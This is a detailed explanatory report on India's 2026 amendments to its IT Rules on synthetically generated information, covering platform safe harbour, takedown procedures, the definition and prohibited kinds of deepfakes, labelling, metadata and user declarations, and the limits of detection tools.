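# India's IT Rules amendments on synthetically generated information and deepfake labelling

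## Platform liability in India and how the amendments came about

India regulates how online platforms handle their users' content mainly through the Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act) and the 2021 Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, known as the IT Rules. The central government's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) makes the IT Rules under the Act. On 10 February 2026, it amended them to cover deepfakes and similar material, which the amendments call synthetically generated information (SGI). SGI is, roughly, artificially made or altered sound and pictures that pass for a real person or event. Since 20 February, platforms have had to keep some kinds of SGI off their services, label the rest, and take down all types of unlawful content faster than before.

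The IT Rules contain no fines of their own. They are enforced through safe harbour, a legal protection that platforms badly want to keep.

### Safe harbour and how a platform loses it

Someone who posts a defamatory video is liable for it. Whether the site hosting it is also liable depends on section 79 of the IT Act, which exempts an "intermediary" from liability for information that other people supply. Besides social networks, the term covers many other services, and Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* lists telecom operators, web hosts, search engines, payment sites and online marketplaces among them.

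Section 79(2) makes this protection conditional. An intermediary must either only provide access to a system that others use, or avoid starting a transmission, choosing its recipients, or selecting or modifying its contents. In both cases it must also exercise due diligence and follow the guidelines the central government prescribes. The IT Rules are those guidelines, and under Rule 7 an intermediary that does not follow them loses safe harbour.

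A platform that loses safe harbour is not automatically liable. A prosecutor or claimant must still show that it broke some other law. But the platform then has to defend itself on the merits over material it did not write, and large platforms carry a great deal of it.

The ban on "modifying" content is hard to reconcile with any duty to moderate it, since a platform that deletes posts is arguably selecting what its users see. The 2026 amendment addresses this by providing that a platform that removes content in compliance with the rules, even by automated means, does not breach the conditions of section 79(2)(a) or (b), according to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a summary on a government-backed information portal.

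Rule 3 requires every intermediary to publish its terms, tell users what they may not post, appoint a grievance officer, answer complaints within fixed times, and remove unlawful content after a court order or an official notice. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Amendments to IT Rules, 2021*, the 2022 amendments also required intermediaries to make reasonable efforts to cause users not to post prohibited content, and allowed users to appeal a grievance officer's decision to a committee that the central government sets up.

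Rule 4 puts further duties on large platforms, legally termed "significant social media intermediaries". These are services that mainly or solely let users interact with each other and have more than five million registered users in India. They must appoint a chief compliance officer who can be personally liable, a law enforcement contact available around the clock, and a grievance officer, all resident in India. They must also publish monthly compliance reports. Those that run messaging services must be able to identify the first sender of a message when a lawful order requires it. Since 2021, large platforms have also been expected under Rule 4(4) to try to detect certain content automatically, including copies of material already taken down.

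### Two routes to a takedown

The state has two main powers to have content removed from the internet, and one requires much more procedure than the other.

Section 69A lets the central government order an intermediary to block public access to information. The permitted grounds are India's sovereignty, integrity and defence, the security of the state, friendly relations with other countries, public order, and the prevention of incitement to serious offences connected with these. The government must record its reasons in writing. Under the 2009 blocking rules, a committee of officials from several ministries examines each request, and the government must make reasonable efforts to find the person who posted the content, or the intermediary, and give them a chance to reply. A separate committee reviews the orders afterwards. In an emergency, the government can block first but must bring the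 request to the examining committee within 48 hours. The rules also require requests and actions taken to be kept confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to see how the safeguards are applied. An intermediary that disobeys a blocking order commits an offence carrying up to seven years in prison.

Under Section 79(3)(b), an intermediary loses its safe harbour if it has "actual knowledge", or a government or its agency notifies it, that someone is using content on its service to commit an unlawful act, and it does not promptly remove that content. Both the central and state governments can issue these notices. The section does not provide for a committee or a hearing. Ignoring a notice is not in itself an offence, but the platform loses its safe harbour if the content is unlawful.

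The Supreme Court considered both provisions in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the case that struck down section 66A, which had made it a crime to send grossly offensive messages online. The court upheld section 69A and its blocking rules, citing their safeguards and the written reasons that allow a person to challenge an order in a High Court. It upheld section 79(3)(b) only by reading it narrowly, so that a platform gains actual knowledge from a court order or a government notification, not from a user's complaint. The judges worried that companies such as Google and Facebook would otherwise have to decide which of millions of requests were legitimate. The order or notification must also relate to the grounds on which Article 19(2) of the Constitution allows restrictions on speech, such as public order, decency, defamation and contempt of court.

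The judgment is somewhat inconsistent on the role of officials. Its main passage on section 79 ties actual knowledge to a court order, while its formal conclusions refer to either a court order or a notification from the government. Much of the later argument over takedown notices is about whether the reference to government notification gives officials a separate power to order removal without the section 69A safeguards.

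### From advisories to a draft

Deepfakes became a political issue in India in November 2023, when a manipulated video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna spread widely. JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023) reports that the government responded that December with an advisory telling platforms to comply strictly with the existing IT Rules. In a February 2024 answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, a minister said the government was consulting platforms on deepfakes and other misinformation.

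An advisory of March 2024 went further, telling companies to get government permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. MeitY dropped that demand within two weeks after an outcry, but kept a request that services able to produce deepfakes label the output or embed "permanent unique metadata" in it. The phrase reappeared almost unchanged in the draft rules of October 2025. The industry therefore already knew of the labelling idea, but the prospect of losing safe harbour over it was new.

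MeitY has also funded detection research. According to a Delhi High Court order, the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, a state research body, has worked on a system to flag AI-made images and videos and on a portal where the public can submit suspected fakes.

In November 2024 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024) that the IT Act and its rules define offences without distinguishing AI-generated information from any other kind. Under that reading, a defamatory video was already treated the same whether or not it was made with AI. The case for amendment therefore had to be that viewers cannot tell what is synthetic and that the existing rules did not require platforms to tell them.

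In the explanatory note to its draft, MeitY expressed concern about people using synthetic media to spread misinformation, damage reputations, influence elections and commit financial fraud, according to the Indian law firm Nishith Desai Associates. JurisHour adds non-consensual imagery and impersonation to the list, and reports that MeitY aimed to help users recognise synthetic content while leaving room for innovation. The ministry also cited concerns that members of both houses of Parliament had raised, according to ThePrint.

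MeitY released the draft on 22 October 2025. It defined "synthetically generated information" for the first time, in terms broad enough to include text. Services that let people make such content would have had to add a label covering at least a tenth of the image or of the audio's running time. Large platforms would have had to ask uploaders whether their content was synthetic, check the answers by technical means, and label any content they found to be synthetic. The draft set no new takedown deadline.

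### The other amendment of 22 October 2025

On the same day, MeitY issued a second document with the same title as the draft, *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), so the two are easy to confuse. The second document was already final, and MeitY (2025) published it in the Gazette of India as G.S.R. 775(E), to take effect on 15 November 2025. It rewrote Rule 3(1)(d), the rule through which notices under section 79(3)(b) reach platforms, and did not concern AI.

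Only a court order or a written "reasoned intimation" now gives an intermediary actual knowledge under that rule. The official who authorises an intimation must rank at least Joint Secretary, a senior civil service grade, or Director where no Joint Secretary is in post. A police officer who does so must be specially authorised and rank at least Deputy Inspector General. The intimation must state the legal basis, the nature of the unlawful act and the exact location of the content. An officer of at least Secretary rank must review all intimations monthly for necessity and proportionality. The deadline for removal stayed at 36 hours. In the Press Information Bureau's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025), the government presented the change as replacing a loose reference to "notifications" with wording closer to the actual knowledge standard in section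 79(3)(b).

Amnesty International (2026) argues that each successive amendment since 2021 has expanded state control and reduced procedural safeguards. That description fits this amendment poorly, since it took the power to issue intimations away from junior officials and required senior officials to give reasons. The criticism is stronger when applied to what MeitY left unchanged. Everyone who issues or reviews an intimation still works for the executive, and the person who posted the content has no right to a hearing under the rule. MeitY also did not narrow the grounds. Rule 3(1)(d) lists the subjects of Article 19(2) and then adds "any information which is prohibited under any law", which on its face is broader than the Supreme Court's 2015 reading of section 79(3)(b).

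### The consultation

MeitY first gave the public fifteen days, until 6 November 2025, to comment on the SGI draft. *MeitY extends deadline for stakeholder comments on draft AI, deepfake content rules* (Nagar, 2025) reported on 6 November that the ministry had moved the deadline to 13 November after stakeholders asked for more time. Even the extended period was shorter than the thirty-day minimum in the government's Pre-Legislative Consultation Policy of 2014, though that policy is not a statute. In March 2026, MeitY opened its next draft amendment for comment, again for fifteen days, and later extended the period. A submission from JNU, a university in Delhi, called the original fifteen days inadequate.

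Industry and civil society groups both criticised the draft, for partly different reasons. The Internet and Mobile Association of India, which represents the big platforms, told MeitY that the draft was "unimplementable" and could disrupt large parts of the digital economy (Aryan, *AI content norms unimplementable*). The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, warned of overbroad censorship and invasions of privacy (CADE, *IFF issues initial statement on India's draft information technology amendment rules, 2025*). WITNESS (2025), an international group that helps people use video to defend human rights, thought the framework too broad and too centred on platforms. IT for Change (2025) argued that labels and user declarations would do too little to slow the spread of synthetic content. The Data Security Council of India (DSCI) supported the aim and proposed targeted changes,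 and the consumer policy group CUTS commented on the draft rule by rule (*Comments on the Draft Amendments to Information Technology Rules 2021*).

SFLC.in, a legal group working on digital freedoms, questioned whether MeitY could make these changes by rule at all, and argued that Parliament should amend the IT Act instead. The draft relied on section 87 of the Act, which lets the government make rules about blocking procedure and about the guidelines that intermediaries follow. A duty to label lawful videos is hard to fit under either power, although "guidelines" could be read broadly. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a 2023 amendment to the IT Rules on government fact-checking, partly because it went beyond the parent Act. Anand, Bhatnagar and Puranik (2025) also found the draft's obligations constitutionally problematic in *Rethinking India's Draft Rules For Synthetically Generated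 Content*, a comment published a month after the consultation closed.

MeitY does not appear to have published the responses, but several respondents put their own submissions online. In March 2026 the news site MediaNama (2026) filed a request under India's Right to Information Act for the emails that stakeholders had sent the ministry about labelling.

### Notification and corrections

MeitY notified the final rules on 10 February 2026 as G.S.R. 120(E), with effect from 20 February. After the consultation, MeitY narrowed the definition and dropped the fixed label size, and Nishith Desai Associates, in *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes*, recognised several of its own suggestions in the text. But the ministry also added provisions that nobody had commented on because they were not in the draft. NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection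 for Users* reports that the Internet Freedom Foundation objected to sweeping new prohibitions among these additions, and MediaNama (2026) found that MeitY had inserted the new three-hour takedown limit without any separate consultation.

Platforms had ten days to comply. Freshfields called this very little time, and Nishith Desai Associates doubted that companies could make the technical changes, update their policies and train moderators by the deadline. Industry associations asked for talks. On 25 February, with the rules already in force, the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, told companies at a closed meeting that there would be no extensions or exemptions. According to MediaNama, he reasoned that companies should have started changing their products in October, when the draft made the government's intentions clear.

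The October draft gave companies only partial warning of the labelling rules. They knew that some labelling duty was likely, but a company that spent the winter building the draft's ten-per-cent label would have built something the final rules did not require. The draft contained no hint of the takedown limit.

The day after that meeting, MeitY corrected the text in its *Corrigenda* (2026), G.S.R. 148(E). Two citations in the English version had named only the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, India's code of criminal procedure. The corrected text cites the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the penal code that defines the offences, read together with the procedural code. The *Corrigenda* made the same two changes to the Hindi version, added a missing short name for the 2021 rules, and fixed a cross-reference that pointed to the wrong clause.

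## What counts as synthetic content and what is banned

Most of the new duties apply only to synthetically generated information (SGI), which a platform must either block or label. Other files are subject only to the general rules on unlawful content.

### The draft definition and the final one

MeitY's draft defined SGI as any information that someone "artificially or algorithmically" creates or alters with a computer, if it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". A literal reading of this definition would include a spell-checked email.

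Several respondents made this point with different examples. Law School Policy Review (2025) thought the wording could reach filters, colour grading and visual effects, and SFLC.in thought it could also reach text that a computer had rewritten or summarised. DSCI complained that the draft put routine text refinement in the same class as a fabricated video of a public figure, and that the phrase "reasonably appears" was subjective. WITNESS reported that the Internet Freedom Foundation wanted MeitY to withdraw the draft. Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed Rules for AI-Generated Content Amid Deepfake Concerns* raises a different problem, which is that if the law requires labels only on content that appears true, viewers may take the label as a sign that the content is true.

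The final definition, in Rule 2(1)(wa), has four elements, and content must meet all of them.

The content must be audio, visual or both, which excludes text. Nishith Desai Associates note that MeitY confirmed in its answers to frequently asked questions (FAQ) that pure text is not SGI. But the minister Jitin Prasada still included synthetic text among the threats from deepfakes when he defended the rules in the lower house of Parliament in August 2026, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes* (2026).

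The content must also be artificially or algorithmically created or altered using a computer. MeitY carried this requirement over from its draft, and it excludes very little. It does not mention AI, so a fake made by hand in an image editor also meets this requirement.

Next, the content must appear "real, authentic or true". MeitY dropped the word "reasonably" here, but the element still depends on appearances.

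The last element is new and narrows the definition the most. The content must depict an individual or event that viewers cannot, or are unlikely to, distinguish from "a natural person or real-world event". A convincing picture of an empty beach shows neither a person nor an event, so it seems to fall outside the definition. An invented person is probably covered, because "a natural person" is the legal term for any human being. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a condensed copy of the FAQ, includes a realistic video of a virtual human speaking as a real person among its examples of SGI.

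The definition depends on how content appears to a viewer, regardless of what its maker intended. WITNESS had asked for a definition covering material that is "intended, or reasonably likely, to mislead users", with an exemption for satire, art, journalism, education and research that make their context clear. MeitY adopted something close to the "reasonably likely" half and left out intent and the exemption. Nishith Desai Associates observe that people may differ over whether a clip is indistinguishable from reality, so the subjectivity that DSCI disliked remains.

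In its FAQ, MeitY defends the wording by arguing that online services can now generate highly realistic fakes, which enable the kinds of harm it cited when it published the draft. The ministry also wants to protect useful applications, and Vikaspedia lists local-language content, personalised teaching, assistive technology and cheap tools for small businesses among them. Many of these fall outside a definition limited to convincing sound and pictures. There is also a practical argument for ignoring intent, since a platform cannot tell from a clip why someone made it.

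### The three exclusions

Content that meets all four elements is still not SGI if it comes from one of three kinds of ordinary work. Each exclusion has a condition, as SCC Online's close paraphrase (2026) shows.

The definition excludes routine or good-faith editing that does not materially change the substance, context or meaning of the original. This covers colour adjustment, noise reduction, transcription and compression, and MeitY adds cropping and blurring faces or number plates. The definition also excludes routine or good-faith work on documents, presentations, training materials and research outputs, even if the content is hypothetical or follows a template, unless the work produces a false document or false electronic record. The third exclusion covers using computers solely to improve accessibility, clarity, quality, translation or searchability, without generating or altering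 a material part of the recording.

These exclusions addressed much of the criticism. WITNESS's *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) called the exclusion of routine AI-assisted tasks and the limit to audio and visual content "genuine improvements". SFLC.in also welcomed them in *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules* (2026).

The hardest word to apply is "material", as AI dubbing shows. Translation is on the list of excluded purposes, but a tool that translates a speech and voices it in a copy of the speaker's voice generates new audio, and MeitY gives voice cloning as an example of SGI. Such a dub is probably SGI, even if the translation is faithful. A tool that sharpens a blurred face by inventing detail raises the same difficulty. The FAQ can help with these cases, but MeitY says in it that it is not a legal document.

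### The four prohibited kinds

The draft contained no list of banned SGI. JSA (2026), an Indian law firm, describes it as mainly a set of labelling and metadata obligations. The final Rule 3(3) separates prohibited SGI, which platforms must keep off their services, from permitted SGI, which may stay up with a label. It names four prohibited kinds:

- child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and other content that is obscene, pornographic, vulgar, indecent, sexually explicit or invasive of privacy
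- SGI that results in a false document or false electronic record
- SGI that relates to making or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition
- SGI that falsely depicts a person or event in a way likely to deceive, for example by misrepresenting someone's identity, voice, conduct or statements

The sexual category covers much more than abuse. It includes "vulgar" and "indecent" content, which need not involve a victim, so a realistic erotic scene between invented adults appears to be banned.

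The Internet Freedom Foundation, in a statement NewsClick published, objected that the false-document wording was vague enough to cover legitimate research and creative work. The exclusion for good-faith documents only partly answers this objection, because it stops applying if the result is a "false document". A passport made as a film prop might count as a false document. India's penal code uses the same term for forgery and requires dishonesty or fraud, so if courts read the rule the same way, the prop would not count.

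The list is also probably incomplete. WITNESS and the Internet Freedom Foundation both point out that platforms must prevent SGI that violates "any law for the time being in force". That phrase seems open-ended and would cover defamation and election offences, among much else. SFLC.in, however, praised the rules for strictly defining which SGI is unlawful.

### Six cases

Colour-correcting a photo is a routine edit and does not make it SGI, unless the correction changes what the picture conveys, for example by making a daytime gathering look as if it took place at night.

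A subtitled interview is not SGI either, because MeitY treats subtitles as an accessibility aid. The status of false subtitles is less clear. The speaker and voice are real, so nothing in the recording is synthetic, yet Nishith Desai Associates, drawing on the FAQ, include video and audio paired with misleading captions among the possible forms of prohibited SGI. This should probably be read as applying only where the recording itself is synthetic, but the point is open.

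MeitY clearly intends to ban forged degree certificates, and its FAQ lists fake certificates as unlawful SGI, but they fit the definition poorly. A certificate is visual and looks authentic, but it does not obviously depict "any individual or event". A strict reading would exclude certificates from SGI and leave the ban on false documents with little to apply to. A court would probably avoid that result.

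An AI-written article is not SGI because it is text, but an AI-made photograph published with it may be. Freshfields notes that the platform's ordinary duties still apply if the article is defamatory or otherwise unlawful.

An obvious cartoon parody of a politician falls outside the definition because nobody would mistake it for the real person. But if the cartoon speaks in a convincing clone of the politician's voice, the audio alone might meet the definition.

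A realistic satirical clip in which a politician appears to say something he never said is SGI, because it meets all four elements and none of the exclusions mentions satire. A platform must block the clip if it is "likely to deceive" and label it otherwise.

The clip should be permitted SGI if the words are absurd enough that viewers get the joke, but it may be prohibited if the delivery is deadpan and the words are plausible, even though the satirist's purpose is the same. Adding a label does not clearly solve this, because the labelling duty applies only to SGI outside the prohibited kinds, so the platform has to decide first whether the clip is deceptive. A prominent label would make deception unlikely, but the rules do not specify whether to judge the clip with or without the label.

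The Internet Freedom Foundation argued that the ban could capture satire, parody and political commentary. This overstates the risk to parody, since the phrase "likely to deceive" should protect anything that viewers recognise as a joke, but the worry is justified for realistic satire. Business Today's *India's deepfake rules tighten platform liability* (2026) quotes the view that separating satire from malicious disinformation often depends on context and intent, which platforms struggle to judge at scale. Platforms also have an incentive to remove too much, because wrongly leaving a clip up risks their safe harbour, while wrongly removing one in an effort to comply risks very little. DSCI had suggested contextual labels and the standard notice procedure for satire that viewers might take as fact, but MeitY did not write this into the rules.

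### Preventing prohibited SGI and acting against users

Rule 3(3) requires "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", including automated tools, to stop users from making or sharing prohibited SGI. This is a duty to take precautions, so a single deepfake that gets through should not by itself put a platform in breach. It is unclear how good the precautions must be. In *Trust, Traceability and Transparency* (2026), the American Chamber of Commerce in India (AMCHAM India) asked for minimum detection standards and protection for companies that comply in good faith, and warned that platforms may lack the legal expertise to assess violations across all applicable laws.

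Automated filtering works much better for some kinds of banned content than for others. Software can compare an upload with a database of known child abuse images, but, as WITNESS argue, it cannot reliably determine whether the person in an intimate picture consented. Deciding whether a video "falsely" shows a riot requires knowledge of what happened that day. WITNESS would limit filtering before publication to categories such as known child abuse material. They also object that users get no notice when a platform blocks their uploads and have no way to contest the decision.

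Rule 3(1)(cb) also requires a platform to act quickly once it becomes aware of a violation involving SGI, whether it found the violation itself or learned of it from a complaint or any other information, according to SCC Online. This requires platforms to judge users' complaints for themselves, which is in tension with *Shreya Singhal*, where the Supreme Court had spared them that task.

Platforms can remove the content and suspend the account, while preserving evidence for investigators. They must report the offence to the authorities where the law requires it. Every three months, instead of once a year, they must remind users of the consequences of breaking the rules. Services that handle SGI must add a warning about penalties under laws on crime, child protection, elections and sexual harassment at work, among others.

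The most disputed consequence is disclosure of a user's identity to a complainant who is the victim or acts for the victim. The Internet Freedom Foundation called this a mandate that bypasses the courts and invites harassment. But the clause requires disclosure to accord with applicable law. Vikaspedia, which repeats MeitY's FAQ, says disclosure happens where the law requires it and with due process. On that reading, the clause only gives users notice of disclosures that some other law must authorise. However, the rule sets out no procedure. WITNESS notes that it does not require a platform to tell the user beforehand or set a clear threshold for testing the complainant's claim, and wants a judge to authorise each disclosure. Without a judge's approval, a politician who claims to be the victim of a deepfake might learn the name of an anonymous satirist.

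### Tools that make SGI and services that spread it

The draft of Rule 3(3) applied only to services that help users create or alter SGI. The final version also covers services through which people publish, transmit or share it. Nishith Desai Associates think this could extend the rule to messaging apps, listing sites and cloud storage.

The change matters because many deepfakes never pass through a commercial generator. When someone downloads a model and runs it at home, the first company that could stop the result is the one that stores or transmits it. The operator of an image generator has access to the user's instructions, but a storage service has only the finished file, and an end-to-end encrypted messaging service cannot read even that. The words "reasonable and appropriate" may excuse an encrypted service from screening, though the rules do not say so.

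Applying the rules to AI generators is legally difficult. The IT Act defines an intermediary as someone who receives, stores or transmits records for another person, or provides a service with respect to those records. SFLC.in argued that ChatGPT and Claude are not intermediaries because they produce content themselves. On that reading, the IT Rules would not apply to them unless Parliament amended the Act. IT for Change proposed a separate law on AI models, so that a company that both hosts posts and runs a chatbot would be subject to both that law and the rules for intermediaries. Its example was Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI built into the social network X.

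On 2 January 2026, before the SGI rules existed, MeitY sent X a notice under the existing Act and rules because people were using Grok to make and share obscene images of women. Tech Policy Press' *India Cautiously Locks Horns With X Over Grok Undressing Controversy* reports that the ministry demanded an audit of how Grok processes prompts and generates images, to ensure that its safeguards blocked prohibited outputs. It also told X to suspend or delete offending users' accounts and report back within 72 hours. The ministry threatened legal consequences for the platform, its responsible officers and users who broke the law, according to The Wire's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology Orders X to Remove Obscene Content* (2026).

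X took down content and deleted 600 accounts, and government sources said the company had "accepted its mistake", according to Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts*. Less than six weeks later, the final rules turned the demand for working safeguards into an ongoing requirement.

Grok is a convenient example for the ministry because X hosts the images Grok makes and is an intermediary whether or not the chatbot is one. A standalone generator that hosts no posts is harder to regulate this way. If SFLC.in is right about the Act, such a company never had safe harbour, so threatening to remove it would have no effect. The company might instead be directly liable for what its model produces.

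## Labels, embedded metadata and user declarations

SGI that is not prohibited may stay online if viewers can tell that it is synthetic. MeitY changed its position on the label's size between the draft and the final rules. In April 2026 it also proposed changing how long the label must stay on screen.

### The ten per cent label

The draft of Rule 3(3) would have required services that let people make or alter SGI to add a label covering at least ten per cent of the visual display. For audio, the label would have had to fill the first ten per cent of the running time.

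This is a large label. On a vertical phone video, typically 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, a tenth of the area is equivalent to a full-width band 192 pixels high. The disclosure would have taken up the first six seconds of a 60-second audio clip and the first six minutes of an hour-long podcast. A five-second voice message would have needed only half a second, which is too short to speak a warning. A percentage works poorly for audio because saying "this is AI-generated" takes the same time whatever the length of the clip.

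The draft's wording was also muddled. MeitY (2025) let services choose between a label and "permanent unique metadata or identifier", but required either one to be visible or audible, although metadata is stored inside a file, where viewers do not normally see it. The draft set no minimum time for a visual label to stay on screen. The ten per cent figure applied only to services that help people make SGI. Under a separate provision, Rule 4(1A), the labels added by large platforms would only have had to be clear and prominent.

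In its submission, WITNESS called the overlay impractical, inaccessible and incompatible with existing global standards, and warned that such labels would stigmatise legitimate uses of AI. It pointed out that Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires disclosure but does not specify a label size. It proposed markers suited to the context, such as a notice at the start of a video, backed by metadata that reveals tampering. Companies that build and deploy AI tools would attach this metadata. Platforms would preserve and display it, and would not be liable if nobody had attached any.

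According to MyInd's *Prominent AI labels, faster takedowns*, a senior government official said technology companies had complained that the label would leave less room for the content and make it less appealing to viewers. The official said MeitY dropped the ten per cent figure after these consultations. The figure was never in force, though some online summaries still give it as the law.

The final Rule 3(3)(a)(ii) requires a prominent label, which JSA describes as "easily noticeable and adequately perceivable". For audio, a spoken or other audible disclosure must come before the content. In both cases, people must be able to recognise the content as SGI immediately. Services choose the size and format themselves, and AMCHAM India advises them to record their reasons for the design. This flexibility works better than a percentage for short audio, but it is harder to enforce. A pale icon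 in the corner of a busy video probably fails the test and a 192-pixel band certainly passes, but services have to guess where the minimum lies between them.

### What the tool must add

A shop might use an online AI tool to make a 30-second advert in which a realistic but invented presenter describes the shop's saris in Hindi. The advert is SGI because the presenter looks like a real person. If it does not deceive anyone about a person or event, it is permitted SGI.

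The tool must visibly label the advert and embed permanent metadata or some other technical record of the file's origin, including a unique identifier for the service that made or changed it. Other software, or an investigator, can use this record to trace the file to the tool.

The best-known standard for recording a file's origin and edits comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A tool that follows it attaches a record of how it made or edited the file and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Software that later opens the file can check whether the signature is valid and whether anyone has altered the file or the record since signing.

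The signature does not stop anyone from deleting the record. Platforms usually compress videos again after upload, which creates a new file without the record unless the platform deliberately carries it over. A screenshot or screen recording copies only what is on the screen. An invisible watermark, which a tool hides in the picture or sound itself, can survive some of these changes, but not all. Ordinary metadata is often less durable than a watermark printed on the picture, because a screenshot removes the metadata and keeps the watermark. NDTV's *The Unerasable Mark* nevertheless presents embedded metadata as a deeper layer of protection than visible watermarks, which people can crop out.

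MeitY did not require C2PA or any other open standard. WITNESS objects that each service can therefore invent its own scheme, which other platforms may be unable to read. The rules also do not require services to sign the metadata, so a platform may be unable to tell whether someone has changed it. These gaps are serious because metadata is of little use to a platform that cannot read or trust it.

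WITNESS also complains that the identifier shows which service handled a file but not what the AI did to it. The complaint holds for the shop's advert, where the identifier would be the same whether the tool had invented the presenter or changed the words of a real one. One of WITNESS's own examples, a human rights group that uses AI to subtitle its footage, is a poor one because the definition excludes subtitling as an accessibility use.

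Labelling at the point of creation fails if people use a tool that adds no label or metadata, which is easy to do with a downloaded model. WITNESS notes that the wording of Rule 3(3) might be broad enough to cover companies that develop models, but that in practice the burden falls on the platforms that host the content.

### "Where technically feasible"

Services must embed metadata only to the extent that it is technically feasible. As JSA and Nishith Desai Associates describe the rule, this qualification does not apply to the visible or audible label, so a service that cannot embed an identifier must still label the content.

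The rules do not define "feasible". AMCHAM India, whose members include many of the companies concerned, thinks that a platform is not in breach if it cannot embed metadata without disrupting its existing workflows, provided it makes good-faith efforts to do so as the technology matures. This seems too generous. Changing a workflow may be expensive without being technically impossible, and almost every new duty disrupts some workflow. The exception more naturally covers a file format that cannot hold the data, or a live audio call that produces no file at all. Until MeitY or a court decides the point, a company that relies on AMCHAM India's reading risks losing its safe harbour.

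### Who can trace the identifier

The identifier has to point to a service, not to a user. A company could arguably comply by putting the same code in everything its tool produces, which would reveal nothing about who made a particular file. It could also give every file its own code and log which account made it. Anyone with both the file and the log could then find the user.

WITNESS objects that the rules do not prevent the government from making companies do this matching. The rules do not limit what personal data a service may put in the metadata, and they do not require the user's consent. In its 2025 submission, WITNESS had proposed barring identifying information about users from the metadata unless they gave explicit and informed consent, but MeitY did not adopt the proposal. Rahul P., a research fellow at the National Law School of India University in Bengaluru, also argues that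 persistent metadata and automated filtering together threaten privacy and free expression.

Someone who makes a realistic video about police violence and posts it anonymously has much more to lose from such tracing than the shop, which wants people to know who made its advert. The danger depends on how companies design their identifiers and what logs they keep, and the rules leave both choices to them.

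### The user's declaration

The shop now uploads its advert to a large platform. Rule 4(1A) requires the platform to ask, before publication, whether the content is SGI. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, the condensed copy of the FAQ, suggests the question "AI-generated: Yes/No".

Asking users whether they used AI is simple, but the question does not match the legal definition of SGI. Someone who fakes a photograph by hand in an image editor can truthfully answer "No", even though the result may be SGI. Someone who used AI only to remove background noise from a genuine interview may answer "Yes", although noise reduction is an excluded edit. A question that followed the legal definition would be more accurate, but few users would understand it. AMCHAM India expects a clearly worded switch to produce more honest answers than a buried or confusing prompt, which is plausible for users willing to tell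 the truth.

Fraudsters have a strong incentive to lie when asked to declare whether their content is synthetic. Nishith Desai Associates expects platforms to write the duty to declare into their terms of use and to remove content or suspend accounts when users answer falsely. These penalties may deter a business with an established account, but they will do much less to deter someone who opens a new account to post one fake video.

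Only large platforms have a specific duty to collect user declarations. A small video site that lets people share SGI still has to label it under Rule 3(3), but if a file arrives without a label or metadata, the site may have no practical way of knowing that it needs a label.

### The platform's check

Before publishing content, a large platform must use appropriate technical measures to verify the user's declaration, taking into account the content's nature, format and source. If the declaration or the check confirms that the content is SGI, the platform must label it.

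The easiest check is to look for metadata. If the shop's tool embedded a record that the platform can read, the platform can apply the label even if the shop answered "No". Missing metadata is weak evidence either way, because many genuine videos have none, and fakes may have lost theirs or never had any.

The platform may then use a detector, a program that looks for statistical traces of AI generation and typically gives each file a score. The platform has to choose the score at which it applies a label. With a lower threshold, it catches more fakes but also labels more genuine videos as synthetic.

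WITNESS says that detection tools perform inconsistently across file types and contexts on its own benchmark, TRIED, with significant false positives and false negatives. AMCHAM India says that no current detector is accurate enough to act on without a significant number of false alarms. Neither gives error rates, and neither is neutral. AMCHAM India's members would have to pay for the detectors, and WITNESS has long campaigned for provenance standards as the better approach. Their agreement is still some evidence, because one is a business lobby and the other a human rights group. However, both were writing in February 2026 or earlier, and detectors and generators have developed since.

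Even a fairly good detector makes many mistakes when most uploads are genuine. Suppose a platform receives a million videos, 50,000 of them SGI, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the SGI and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It would correctly flag 45,000 videos and miss 5,000. It would also flag 19,000 genuine videos, so about three in ten of its "synthetic" labels would be wrong. If only 10,000 of the million were SGI, the same detector would flag 9,000 videos correctly and 19,800 wrongly, so most of its labels would be wrong.

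Even a perfect detector of AI use could not establish whether content is SGI because, as WITNESS told MeitY, detectors cannot distinguish between different uses of AI. A genuine interview with AI noise reduction and a fabricated one may both contain traces of AI, but only the fabricated one is SGI. A platform that labels everything its detector flags will therefore label content that the definition deliberately excludes.

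IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) reports that an official statement in August listed two of the government's own detection tools, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, among its measures against deepfakes. A detector trained mostly on English speech may do worse on other languages, so the tools' accuracy on Indian languages would matter for the shop's Hindi advert and for any platform that wanted to use them.

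### "Knowingly permitted"

A platform fails in its due diligence if it knowingly permits, promotes or fails to act on SGI that breaks the rules. The natural reading is that "knowingly" applies to all three verbs, so a platform that misses a fake despite a reasonable check has not failed in its due diligence.

The explanation attached to Rule 4(1A) requires large platforms to take "reasonable and proportionate" technical steps to check declarations, which allows for some mistakes. But it also requires them to ensure that no SGI goes up without a declaration or label, so read literally, any miss would be a breach. Nishith Desai Associates point out that the rules do not set a threshold for knowledge or clarify whether a platform could lose its safe harbour over an inadvertent miss.

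Suppose the detector gives the shop's advert a 70 per cent chance of being synthetic, and the platform publishes it without a label because its threshold is 90 per cent. The platform did not know that the advert was SGI, but it had a recorded reason to suspect that it was. A court could reasonably rule for or against the platform. "Actual knowledge" in Rule 3(1)(d) is much clearer, because it requires a court order or a reasoned intimation.

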